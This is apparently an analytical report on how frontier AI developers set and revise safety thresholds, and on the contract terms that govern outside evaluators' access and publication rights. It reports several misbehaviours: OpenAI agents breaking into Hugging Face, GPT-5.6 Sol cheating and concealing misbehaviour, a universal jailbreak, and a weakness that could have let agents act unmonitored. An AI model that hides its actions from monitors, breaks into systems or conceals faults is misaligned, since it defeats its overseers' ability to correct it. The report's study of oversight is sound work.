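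A rate of 1.97 times the baseline is very close to the threshold of double the baseline. In Anthropic's example, computing power and better methods normally produce a combined ninefold gain in a year, so doubling the rate would produce an 81-fold gain, and 1.97 times the rate would produce about a 76-fold gain. Nobody can measure AI progress precisely enough to be confident about a difference that small.

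METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that the models had crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not. After reading METR's wider assessment, Cotra concluded in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

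On November 10, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026) writes in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the company based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on observations of current ones. According to a document dated November 9, Anthropic's newest released model did not seem to have met the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the policy lets Anthropic count expected progress. This allows the company to act before slow-moving evidence arrives, but outsiders can't check the forecasts behind the decision. Anthropic didn't say which future models it meant or how much acceleration it expected.

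The July revision did not stop Anthropic from declaring the threshold met. It may have delayed the declaration, but nobody published a verdict under the earlier wording, so readers can't tell. Anthropic made the declaration in a stock-market prospectus, where a company has legal reasons to disclose risks fully. It also had little to lose, because the policy does not require a pause at this point. The policy requires delays only in certain circumstances, for example if Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model.

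Anthropic has since slowed some of its work voluntarily. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports that Anthropic announced on November 30 that it would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. It also postponed training its next model by at least six weeks. In the same announcement, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days.

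### Who decided that GPT-5.5 was safe enough

A company can accept that its model is dangerous without safeguards and still release it if it judges the safeguards adequate. OpenAI's release of GPT-5.5 in April 2026 depended on such a judgement. Transformer reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found it the most capable model in the world on individual cyber tasks. It could complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take an expert an estimated 20 hours. Anthropic had decided against a general release of Mythos, a model of similar ability. OpenAI instead released GPT-5.5 publicly, set it to refuse dangerous requests from ordinary users, and gave vetted users more freedom.

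The institute's experts took six hours to find a universal jailbreak, a method of getting round the safeguards for many kinds of request. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and decided that the model was safe enough to release, although the institute could not verify the fix. OpenAI had no obligation to wait for the institute's approval.

A stricter rule would count a serious weakness as fixed only after an outside tester has tried again to break the safeguards and failed. The second test would need to be longer than the first. Suppose experts need six hours on average to find a jailbreak and are equally likely to succeed in any hour. Even if the fix did nothing, they would have a 37% chance of finding no jailbreak in six hours, but less than a 2% chance of finding none in 24. A day of expert testing would therefore have been much better evidence than repeating the original test, though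 it could still miss a weakness that the fix had made harder to find. Someone would also have to decide how much testing was enough for a model this capable.

### What Europe leaves to developers

Developers keep much of the authority to set the pass mark under the European Union's Code of Practice, a voluntary way for makers of general-purpose AI models to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), developers define levels of risk, justify the point at which a risk becomes unacceptable, and decide whether their own model has reached it. They can go ahead only if they judge the risks acceptable.

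The Code limits how developers set the pass mark. The levels must be measurable, and at least one must be a level no model has reached yet, so developers have to set a pass mark before they know how a model will do against it. They must also forecast when their models will pass the highest level already reached, which gives outsiders a prediction to check. They must leave a safety margin for weak tests and for safeguards that people may get round.

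The EU's AI Office and independent evaluators have roles in safety evaluations, but neither sets the threshold. The AI Office receives the full, unredacted framework within five business days of the developer confirming it. It receives each update on the same terms, with the reasons for the change. Developers have to give independent evaluators free access to their most capable models, including versions with few safety restrictions, unless the model is as safe as one already available. They also have to document external evaluations in a report before release.

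The European Commission's powers to request information, obtain access to models and order recalls were due to take effect in August 2026. *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (Uuk, 2026) describes proposed rules that would let the Commission's evaluators examine model weights, use the same access as a company's employees, and make the company turn off logging that might reveal what they were testing. With these powers, the Commission could use its own evidence to challenge a developer's judgement, even though the developer had written the threshold.

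### Laws that count only catastrophes

Laws can also base a threshold on the size of a possible harm rather than on what a model can do. In 2026, Anthropic sent Congress a draft bill under which the government would act only if an evaluation found an "imminent catastrophic risk". According to Kalkar and colleagues, the risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or loss of control of a model, with the potential to kill at least 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage.

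The figures in Anthropic's draft are not unusual. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, found that US bills on frontier AI generally used thresholds of 50 to 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. OpenAI's framework reserves "severe harm" for thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The word "imminent" in Anthropic's draft limits the government more than the figures do. Another federal draft, described by Roll Call, uses "foreseeable and material risk", which can cover a danger years away. It would also require developers to publish the thresholds they used to judge that risk. The law would then set the amount of harm, and the developer would decide which test results indicated a risk of it.

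Kalkar and colleagues argue that such thresholds add to the neglect of common harms by letting developers decide what gets evaluated. Suppose an AI system wrongly denies 100,000 people benefits worth $5,000 each. The loss is $500 million, half the financial threshold, and it comes from none of the three listed dangers, so an evaluator hired to look for catastrophes would have no reason to test for such errors.

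Legislators can reasonably limit a law to the worst risks and leave others to separate rules, but this narrow focus does more damage if the law also overrides those rules. In a policy framework published in June, Anthropic (2026) proposed that a federal law should override state laws only on the specific matters it covered. But Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, quotes the policy advocate Nathan Calvin, who complained that the later draft bill would override significant parts of state law. Calvin also thought it set "an enormously high bar" for the government to block a model.

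Anthropic's June framework offered lawmakers several ways to prevent regulators from overreaching. One option would bar the agency from acting on its own assessment of risk. It could act if a developer skipped a required evaluation, used an unqualified evaluator or gave the evaluator too little access, or if the developer's or evaluator's assessment found a significant risk of catastrophe. This would protect companies from arbitrary decisions, but it would also prevent the agency from acting on a danger that everyone else had missed. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) called for legislation that would also require audits and limit how fast AI can improve itself.

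### A declaration worth billions

OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft once included a pass mark with direct financial consequences. Microsoft had rights to OpenAI's technology, but not to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defined as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI's board could decide when the company had reached it.

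This gave OpenAI a reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft a reason to dispute it. The definition was open to dispute because "most economically valuable work" could mean most jobs, most tasks or most of what people earn. The companies reportedly also agreed on a financial test, the ability to generate about $100 billion in profits. Profits are easier to measure, but they depend on prices, competition and accounting as well as the AI's abilities.

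In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft announced that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had reached AGI. A declaration would also have fewer consequences, because Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products until 2032, including models developed after AGI. The panel's verdict could still end OpenAI's revenue-sharing payments and Microsoft's access to OpenAI's confidential research methods. The companies did not explain in the announcement who would choose the panel or what test it would apply.

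Under a further agreement in April 2026, the payments continue until 2030 regardless of OpenAI's technological progress, with a cap on the total. An AGI declaration therefore no longer appears to matter financially. The expert panel would have taken the verdict away from the party that stood to gain from it. The later change went further by leaving much less to gain. This solution can't work for safety thresholds, because their purpose is to trigger something burdensome when a model crosses them.

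### Fixed thresholds and movable ones

A threshold that only an outsider can change protects against self-serving revisions, but it can quickly become outdated. Anthropic's proposed law would cover large developers whose models take more than 10^25 calculations to train. If better methods cut the computing power needed for a given ability to a third every year, then after two years a company could build an equally dangerous model with about a ninth as much, well below the limit. Anthropic suggests that a threshold based on capabilities may eventually work better.

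Outdated thresholds can also be too strict. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, required stronger safeguards for models able to copy themselves and operate independently. A year later, the company concluded that the level of ability it had originally chosen did not justify those safeguards, and made it a trigger for further testing instead. If a law had fixed the original threshold, Anthropic might have had to spend money and staff time on protections it no longer thought necessary.

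Developers can correct such mistakes quickly, but they can also loosen a requirement just before it would apply to them. On May 14, 2025, Anthropic narrowed the security standard it required for more dangerous models, removing the need to protect against sophisticated insiders, such as employees able to steal the weights. Eight days later, it applied that standard for the first time, to its new model Claude Opus 4. Anthropic said the main danger was many people bypassing a model's filters, not a few employees stealing it. That may be right, but the timing was bad because readers couldn't tell whether Anthropic would have made the same argument if it had already met the stricter standard.

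Holden Karnofsky, who helped METR develop the idea of responsible scaling policies and later joined Anthropic, defends revising them. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he calls for treating them as "works in progress rather than sacred cows". A commenter on the essay replied that Anthropic employees had repeatedly presented the policy as an explicit commitment that people should hold the company to. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, argues that it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain promises it won't follow. It also raises the concern that other companies will use Anthropic's revision as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

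Anthropic has a good argument that stopping alone might only let less careful companies take the lead. That could justify continuing after crossing a threshold, but it doesn't justify changing the threshold's definition. A company could keep the old definition, report that it had crossed the threshold, and explain why it was continuing.

**Advance notice.** Anthropic publishes changes to its policy on or before the day they take effect, and under the EU's Code the AI Office may not see an update until after it takes effect. If Anthropic had needed to give 90 days' notice, its July 2026 revision would have taken effect on October 6, and the August risk report would have used the earlier wording. The May 2025 change would have come too late to apply to Claude Opus 4. A company would have to keep a faulty threshold for three months, but it could avoid most of the harm by applying stricter rules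 at once and delaying only looser ones. Notice gives outsiders time to object, but it doesn't give them the power to stop a change.

Anthropic's board approves revisions to the company's policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which was set up to keep the company to its public mission. This partly separates the decision from the staff who want to release a model, but the board is still part of the company. Kalkar and colleagues propose that an oversight body review any change to an evaluator's decision criteria once an evaluation has begun. The same body could review changes to a developer's thresholds. It would need technical staff, and it would have to work quickly, since Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026. Many of the changes were minor, so the body could review only those that might turn a fail into a pass.

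A rule against loosening requirements for a model under test would have kept the stricter security standard in place for Claude Opus 4. The company would have to record when testing begins. The start of training is a safer date than the first formal evaluation, because a company could run informal tests, see a bad result and change the threshold before testing officially started. The rule would need an exception for genuine errors, and an outsider should approve its use.

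The rule doesn't fit a threshold that depends on progress across several models, such as Anthropic's for automated research. A company could instead fix the wording for each reporting period, such as six months. It is sometimes unclear whether a revision loosens a threshold or only clarifies it. Anthropic described its April 2026 changes as minor clarifications, but the policy's changelog mentions "some substantive changes" to the research threshold. The company could settle such doubts by publishing the verdicts under both the old and new wording, as with a corrected scoring rule.

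## Agreeing on access, review and publication

Before outside evaluators can test an unreleased model or inspect a company's safety practices, they have to sign an agreement with the company. The agreement sets what they may examine, for how long, whom they may talk to and what they may publish. The company can influence the findings through any of these terms without changing the test questions. For example, if it supplies an early, weaker version of a model, evaluators can test it soundly and report the result honestly but still mislead readers about the version that customers get.

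Embedded evaluators could avoid some of these limits. They are outside assessors who work inside an AI company with access close to an employee's. In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit them, and then had to negotiate what the promise required.

### From promises to contracts

METR had already tried the arrangement on a small scale. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, one METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic in March 2026 attacking some of the systems that monitor the company's AI agents, and found several previously unknown weaknesses. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and researchers from METR and Redwood Research went to OpenAI to investigate.

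In September, Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting embedded evaluators. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then promised "employee-like access" on September 12. Reuters reports that Amodei wanted evaluators to publish key findings "without editorial control", and that OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" days later. In a letter that more than 200 researchers have signed, evaluators asked for control over their findings, broad access and protection from retaliation as minimum conditions.

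On September 29, President Trump and executives from six companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to National Law Review, the accord has four layers. Each company should monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that these controls work, have an independent auditor or evaluator check them too, and have an independent board committee oversee the reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no legal duty or penalty. It also has no rules on who counts as independent, how an auditor should test, or whether anyone publishes the results. A company could therefore follow the accord and still do much less than Altman and Amodei had promised.

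Two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that, as recently as October 5, Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. One person said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on by October 8. Anthropic replied that the description did not fit all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own conclusions and what they published. But it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators, which is a form of editorial control.

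OpenAI told Reuters that it was not seeking approval rights over the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. But CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that METR and Redwood could not independently disclose the redactions when they reviewed OpenAI's monitoring system over the summer.

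On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four evaluators. The evaluators' work concerns alignment, meaning whether models act as their developers intend.

| Evaluator | What it examines | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against OpenAI's intentions, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; OpenAI selects the employees they may talk to; two public reports |
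| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results | METR sets its own priorities within that run; a second assessment, of monitoring, awaits agreement on scope |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests catch deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks; OpenAI approves the staff; no published results on internal-only models |
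| Goodfire | Models' internal workings during training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers; Goodfire will also publish some |

Transluce wrote in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale noted in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the four can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI answered that embedded evaluations have no agreed standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

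Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, objects that OpenAI could dictate different terms to each evaluator. Different tasks need different access, so the variation alone proves little. Zvi Mowshowitz raises the more serious objection that none of the four evaluators will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments.

OpenAI had also dismissed three safety researchers closely involved with the Hugging Face investigation. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for the outside investigators. According to Mowshowitz, the ostensible reason was inappropriate sharing of information during an outside collaboration on safety. The researchers accuse OpenAI of retreating from Altman's promise. Korbak called the promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to walk back quietly. Another of the three, Mikita Balesni, recalled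 seeing outside auditors bargain for small improvements in access. He said he asked colleagues why this was necessary after Altman's public commitment, and nobody had a good answer.

Both accounts could be true. The researchers may have broken a rule on sharing information, and OpenAI may also have retreated from its promise. Either way, employees who have seen colleagues lose their jobs after working with outsiders may speak less freely to the next evaluator.

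### Scope, model version and depth of access

The scope clause limits which failures an evaluator can find. In October, METR proposed a broad survey of misalignment, and OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the November agreement covers less. The largest training run is a sensible place to look for trouble, so OpenAI's choice isn't obviously self-serving. But if a serious fault were equally likely to be in any of five runs, a flawless review of one run would miss it 80% of the time.

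A developer can also restrict the kind of advice it receives. METR (2025) reviewed OpenAI's experiments on whether someone could retrain its downloadable model gpt-oss-120b to make it dangerous. OpenAI supplied guidelines on which recommendations were in scope, and METR described that scope as intentionally narrow. METR made 17 recommendations. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company recorded which outside suggestions it had adopted and gave reasons for rejecting others. A narrow review can improve a company's methods, but it doesn't establish that the model is safe.

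The model-version clause matters because developers keep changing a model until shortly before launch. For GPT-4.5, METR tested an earlier version than the one OpenAI released. Ideally, an evaluator gets both the final version with its safeguards, which customers will use, and a version without them, which shows what the model could do if someone bypassed the safeguards. OpenAI gave METR both for GPT-5.6 Sol. A model tested only with its safeguards may refuse dangerous tasks it can do, and so look less capable than it is.

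Even testing the final version of a model may reveal too little if the model hides its aims. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated and concealed misbehaviour in fairly obvious ways. This somewhat reassured METR, because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse tendencies. METR would worry more about a later model that showed far fewer faults, since that model might have learned to avoid detection. Apollo Research therefore wants outsiders to examine the whole training process, including intermediate versions, training data and reward signals.

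*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three depths of access to a model. With black-box access, an evaluator can only send questions and read the answers, sometimes with the model's reasoning. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internal calculations. White-box access gives the evaluator access to the whole system and the ability to retrain it. Shallow access can lead an evaluator to overestimate a danger or miss one, but only the second error makes it easier for the developer to launch the model.

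The Hugging Face investigation shows how restricted access can limit findings. The investigators could not question the model involved or reach the infrastructure data directly. They also had so much material to read that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered less reliable than human researchers.

In the November pilots, evaluators can request more access and OpenAI decides. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* lists three grounds on which OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo: technical infeasibility, security risks and intellectual property. OpenAI agreed not to withhold anything merely because it is unfavourable, but Apollo can hardly check this because it can't see what OpenAI withholds. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends instead that evaluators get whatever they request unless the developer gives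 them a specific reason for refusing. Transluce has secured a weaker protection. It will publish what it requested, what OpenAI declined and how this affected its conclusions.

### How many days evaluators get

miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, collected publicly disclosed testing times, using an AI model for the research and spot-checking the results. The last row of the table comes from a disclosure by SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biology capabilities, which NPR reported.

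| Model and release date | Evaluator | Testing time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | about 21 days |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | about 14 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |
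| GPT-6 Astra, 2026 | SecureBio | 6 days, of which 4 were business days |

The EU's Code of Practice describes at least 20 business days, or about 28 calendar days, as appropriate for most serious risks and testing methods. None of these evaluations lasted that long. METR came closest, receiving GPT-5 four weeks before release. Many companies don't disclose testing times, so these cases may not be typical.

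Preparation takes up part of any access window, so shortening the window cuts testing time by a larger proportion. If an evaluator needs three business days to connect its tests to a new model and fix faults, a window of 20 business days leaves 17 for testing, while a window of four leaves one. OpenAI had agreed to give SecureBio five business days with Astra, but SecureBio got four, having already reduced the scope of its assessment.

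With a short window, evaluators are also more likely to use tests they already have, which the developer may have seen before. Apollo received one version of Claude Opus 4.6 on January 24, 2026 and another on January 26, ten days before the launch. It expected the necessary experiments to take significant time to develop, and declined to give a formal assessment. Declining was more informative than a hurried all-clear, but Anthropic could still launch the model.

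### Talking to employees

Employees can tell an evaluator which records are missing and which test nobody inside the company trusts. Under Apollo's agreement, OpenAI chooses which employees the evaluators may interview, although Apollo can suggest names. If anyone else at OpenAI approaches the evaluators, the evaluators must involve the company before any substantive conversation. According to Boise State Public Radio, OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to people not on the list.

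A list can hide a problem even if nobody intends it to. Suppose 200 people work on a system, three of them know about a serious fault, and the company approves 20 for interviews. If it picked the 20 at random, the chance that none of the three would be among them is

(180/200) × (179/199) × (178/198) ≈ 0.73

The evaluators would miss all three almost 75% of the time. An employee who knows about the fault could still contact the evaluators, but the company would find out.

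Apollo also can't publish what it learns in these conversations unless it establishes the fact independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. This rule has a reasonable purpose, since an employee may misremember something or know only part of the story. But it also lets OpenAI keep a true statement out of the report by declining to confirm it. Apollo may then disclose that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits its conclusions.

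### Confidentiality and the right to approve

In November 2025, OpenAI published excerpts from its agreements with outside testers. Under one of them, OpenAI's confidential information includes unreleased models, their outputs and any work the evaluator produces using them. An evaluator's test results are therefore OpenAI's confidential information until the model is public. If a bad result persuaded the company to keep a model for internal use, the public might never learn of that result. Similarly, Transluce's pilot will study at least one internal-only model, and Transluce can't publish results about that model.

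Another excerpt makes the terms of the agreement confidential, so an evaluator might be unable to explain why a report omits something. Apollo negotiated an exception, which it calls "meta-transparency" in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). The exception lets Apollo publicly describe the conditions and limits of its work even where it can't publish the evidence.

The 2025 excerpts also require OpenAI's written approval before an evaluator publishes anything. In a note on the independence of its GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation, METR explained that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to review and approve the report. METR and OpenAI informally understood that the review was for confidentiality and intellectual property, and METR says it did not change its conclusions, takeaways or tone as a result. But OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended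 on non-public information. METR therefore warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight that the public could rely on.

METR's statement is good evidence that OpenAI's review did not distort this report. It is much weaker evidence about future reports, because an informal understanding can end when a finding would hurt the company. An approval right can also affect what evaluators write before the company sees a draft. METR and Redwood edited the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their Hugging Face report in response to OpenAI's feedback. They said OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. But they acknowledged that some of their drafting and redaction choices reflected a worry about deterring developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents.

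### What reaches the public

A company can let evaluators write whatever they like and then restrict who reads it. In their summer review of OpenAI's monitoring system, METR and Redwood found a weakness that could have let agents take hundreds of actions unmonitored. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the evaluators had agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

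Goodfire's agreement also puts OpenAI's needs first. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the "primary audience" for Goodfire's work is OpenAI's researchers. The work may well make the models safer, but the public can't use it to check OpenAI's claims.

Blocking a few reports distorts the public record even if every published report is accurate. Suppose evaluators complete ten assessments and four are unfavourable. If companies block two of those four, readers see two unfavourable reports out of eight, or 25% instead of 40%. A public register that lists each assessment when it starts would at least show that two reports were missing.

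Readers may also see an evaluator's findings only in the developer's summary. SecureBio publishes its own report or statement alongside the developer's when it judges this appropriate, so that nobody takes its findings out of context.

### How the agreement ends

A fixed end date can stop an evaluation before the evaluators receive important evidence. The Hugging Face investigators were originally going to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps in the data. If OpenAI had kept to the original plan, the investigators would have had to write their report without those transcripts.

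OpenAI and Transluce intend to follow their pilot with a longer assessment in early 2027, with broader access, but haven't settled the details. Transluce will therefore publish its first report around the time it needs OpenAI's agreement to the longer assessment. The companies and evaluators have also discussed preventing people embedded at one AI company from working at another at the same time. This would protect trade secrets, but it would make an evaluator with few staff more dependent on a single company.

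If the company ends the work early, the agreement should let the evaluator publish what it has found and say that the company ended it. It should also give the evaluator enough time with the data to finish the analysis. Otherwise, a company that dislikes the early results could cancel the project before there is a report to review.

### What AEF-1 asks for

Several evaluators have adopted *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations* (AEF-1), a voluntary standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group. It requires that evaluators have enough technical access to assess the characteristics under evaluation, so a test of a model's answers might need only black-box access, while a test of its internal workings would need more. According to the standard, evaluators often need at least 20 business days to evaluate substantially new systems.

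To be independent under AEF-1, evaluators must limit and disclose conflicts of interest and control their methods and analysis. The transparency conditions require them to describe their methods and results in enough detail for readers to interpret them. Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* cites a further requirement that evaluators publish a policy for reporting the vulnerabilities they find. Transluce warns developers in advance about security flaws, including universal jailbreaks.

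The evaluator SecureBio has published principles that apply the standard and in places go further. SecureBio requests a version of the model without safety filters and reports which versions it received. It accepts no funding that depends on the results. Developers may identify confidential business information in its reports, but they may not remove unfavourable findings. When SecureBio redacts something, it indicates whether the redaction materially affects the conclusions.

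SecureBio has additional rules to protect its test. It regularly tests models on a hold-out set that it shares with nobody. It gives companies only summary statistics, so that they can't train a model to do better on particular tasks. It also reserves the right to decline an evaluation, and publishes corrections if it finds an error or changes its mind.

AEF-1's rules bind the evaluator but not the developer. SecureBio disclosed that it received four business days for Astra, compared with the standard's 20, which let readers discount the result. But OpenAI broke no rule by giving it less time. In practice, AEF-1 works more as a common form for disclosing how far an evaluation fell short than as a minimum standard.

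### Separating secrets from conclusions

Companies have good reasons to redact some information, since a report might reveal how a company trains its models or explain an attack that still works. But the same facts may be necessary for judging the risk, as a person with knowledge of past dealings with the companies told Reuters.

METR and Redwood found a weakness that an agent could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI can legitimately keep the steps secret until it has fixed the problem. It could remove them without changing the safety conclusion, which is that such a method existed and could have hidden that many actions. If OpenAI removed that conclusion, or changed "hundreds" to "some", it would be controlling the finding.

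Evidence is harder to classify. Suppose an evaluator concludes that a monitor is unreliable because it missed 30 of 100 harmful actions. If the company removes those numbers because they would help an attacker, readers have to take the conclusion on trust. Apollo's agreement allows this kind of redaction, and lets Apollo explain how it affects readers' ability to assess the finding. Transluce also sends its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so someone outside management can compare them with the published version. But the committee is part of OpenAI's governance, so it can't replace a neutral referee.

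### A fair review clause

An evaluator could propose wording along these lines:

Under the agreement, the evaluator will send the company a draft report, and the company has 10 business days to request redactions and point out factual errors. If it does not reply in time, the evaluator may publish the draft. The company may request a redaction only to protect a trade secret, personal data, a security weakness it has not fixed, or details that would help someone cause serious harm, and it must identify the passage and the ground. A redaction that protects an unfixed weakness lapses after 90 days. If the parties disagree about a redaction, a neutral referee whom they chose before the work began will read the full text and decide within five business days. The evaluator may publish the undisputed parts in the meantime. The evaluator decides the wording of its conclusions, and the company may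 publish a reply. The report will state how many passages the evaluator removed, on what grounds, and whether this affects the support for its conclusions. It will also list any access that the company refused. The evaluator may find that there is too little evidence to judge a claim, and the company may not describe this finding as a pass. These rights continue if either party ends the agreement early.

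The deadline prevents a company from delaying a report by leaving its review unfinished. Google's Project Zero, which looks for security flaws in other companies' software, uses a similar rule. Help Net Security's *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (2026) explains that the team publishes on schedule whether or not the maker has fixed the flaw. The team dropped most exceptions because negotiating them had become unmanageable as the number of flaws grew. Software makers objected that a sudden switch to a much shorter deadline would expose unfixed flaws to attackers. An AI evaluator also risks giving attackers useful information, and could permanently leave the most harmful details out of its report, as SecureBio does.

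An AI evaluator working under a confidentiality agreement needs the company's permission to publish, unlike Project Zero, which can publish without the software maker's permission. The contract therefore has to state that the company's silence counts as consent. For tests before release, the evaluator should also have the right to publish its overall conclusion on launch day. Otherwise, the company could release the model during the three weeks that the review and a dispute might take.

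The referee needs enough technical knowledge to distinguish trade secrets from information that is merely embarrassing, and must have no continuing business with either party. A retired judge with an independent technical adviser might be suitable. Under OpenAI's current procedure, Transluce's disputes go to a contact at the company, then to executives and the board committee, so OpenAI makes the final decision at every stage.

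The sixth term lets evaluators report insufficient evidence, an option that Kalkar and colleagues propose for verifiers. Suppose a developer claims that its models have never tried to disable monitoring during internal use, but gives the evaluator records for only two of the past six months. If the evaluator reports only that it found no such attempts, readers could take that as support for the whole claim. Under this term, it can report that it found no attempts in those two months and had insufficient evidence for the other four. The evaluator should have to explain what evidence was missing, so that it can't use this option to avoid a difficult judgement.

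A company might respond to a strict clause by offering less access. METR's view lends some support to this concern, because it values trying new kinds of evaluation without the friction of a formal oversight relationship. Its summer pilot with Redwood gave the evaluators a close look at OpenAI's internal code but weak publication rights. They found real faults, which OpenAI says it has fixed. An evaluator might reasonably accept such terms for a first trial meant mainly to help the company, but they are much harder to justify when the company intends to cite the evaluation as public evidence that its models are safe.

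Kokotajlo told NPR that developers "have all the bargaining power", and that changing this would take laws that require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* cites one step in that direction, Illinois' SB 315, which requires large developers to hire a third party each year to audit their compliance with its rules.

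## Paying and appointing evaluators

A developer can give evaluators a contractual right to publish and still be free to hire someone else next time. An arrangement in which the scored party chooses and pays its own evaluator is called issuer-pays, after bond issuers, who pay for their own credit ratings. There is little evidence on how this affects results in AI evaluation, because the field is so new, but there is a good deal from finance, pollution control and medicine.

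### How banks shopped for ratings

A credit rating agency grades a bond by how likely the borrower is to repay it, with AAA as the top grade. Investors paid for these grades until the 1970s, when the main agencies began charging issuers instead. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid agencies to rate securities built from home loans, many of them made to risky borrowers. Kalkar and colleagues explain that if one agency refused a bank a AAA grade, the bank could go to another. According to the US government's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (2011), 83% of the mortgage securities that Moody's rated AAA in 2006 later lost that grade.

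An unfavourable report costs an evaluator, on average,

rV + sB

Here V is the profit the evaluator expects from future assessments of the same client, and r is how much the report lowers its chance of getting that work. B is the profit from any other business with the client, and s is how much the report lowers the chance of keeping it. Suppose an evaluator expects six more assessments worth $500,000 each in profit, and a harsh report lowers its chance of getting them by 40 percentage points. Its expected loss is $1.2 million. If it also has consulting work worth $50 million in profit, and the report lowers its chance of keeping that by 5 points, the expected loss rises by $2.5 million. The evaluator has to weigh this loss against the damage to its reputation if a lenient report proves wrong, which could take years.

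Ratings shopping can mislead investors even if every agency is honest. *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity* (Skreta and Veldkamp, 2009) models agencies that make unbiased errors and an issuer that publishes only the best rating. If the errors have a standard deviation of one grade, the best of three ratings will be about 0.85 grades too high on average. Companies that published only the highest of several private Arena scores gained in the same way.

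The clearest evidence on payment comes from bond ratings in the 1970s. Moody's started charging issuers in 1970, four years before Standard & Poor's (S&P). In *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012) found that S&P rated the same bonds lower than Moody's did while only Moody's charged issuers. Once S&P charged them too, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. The rise came from bonds with higher expected fees or weaker credit, where an agency had the most to gain from leniency.

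Studies of the crisis itself are harder to interpret. Griffin and Tang (2012), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, examined 916 securities that repackaged other debts. A leading agency often rated a larger share of a security AAA than the agency's own model supported, and the securities with the largest adjustments later suffered the worst downgrades. Either pressure from issuers or misplaced optimism could explain this. The agencies also underestimated how far house prices could fall nationwide at once, a mistake they could have made no matter who paid them. Having issuers pay probably inflated ratings, but it doesn't explain the whole failure.

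AI companies that choose their evaluators can shop around for a lenient one, much as the banks did with rating agencies. They have less reason to, because they can usually sell a model without any evaluator's approval, while a bank needed a high rating to sell to many investors. They will have more reason if laws, insurers or customers begin to require a pass. An AI evaluator also risks less by being lenient than a rating agency did, because bad ratings were exposed when borrowers defaulted, while a wrong verdict on a rare catastrophe might never be.

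### An experiment with pollution auditors

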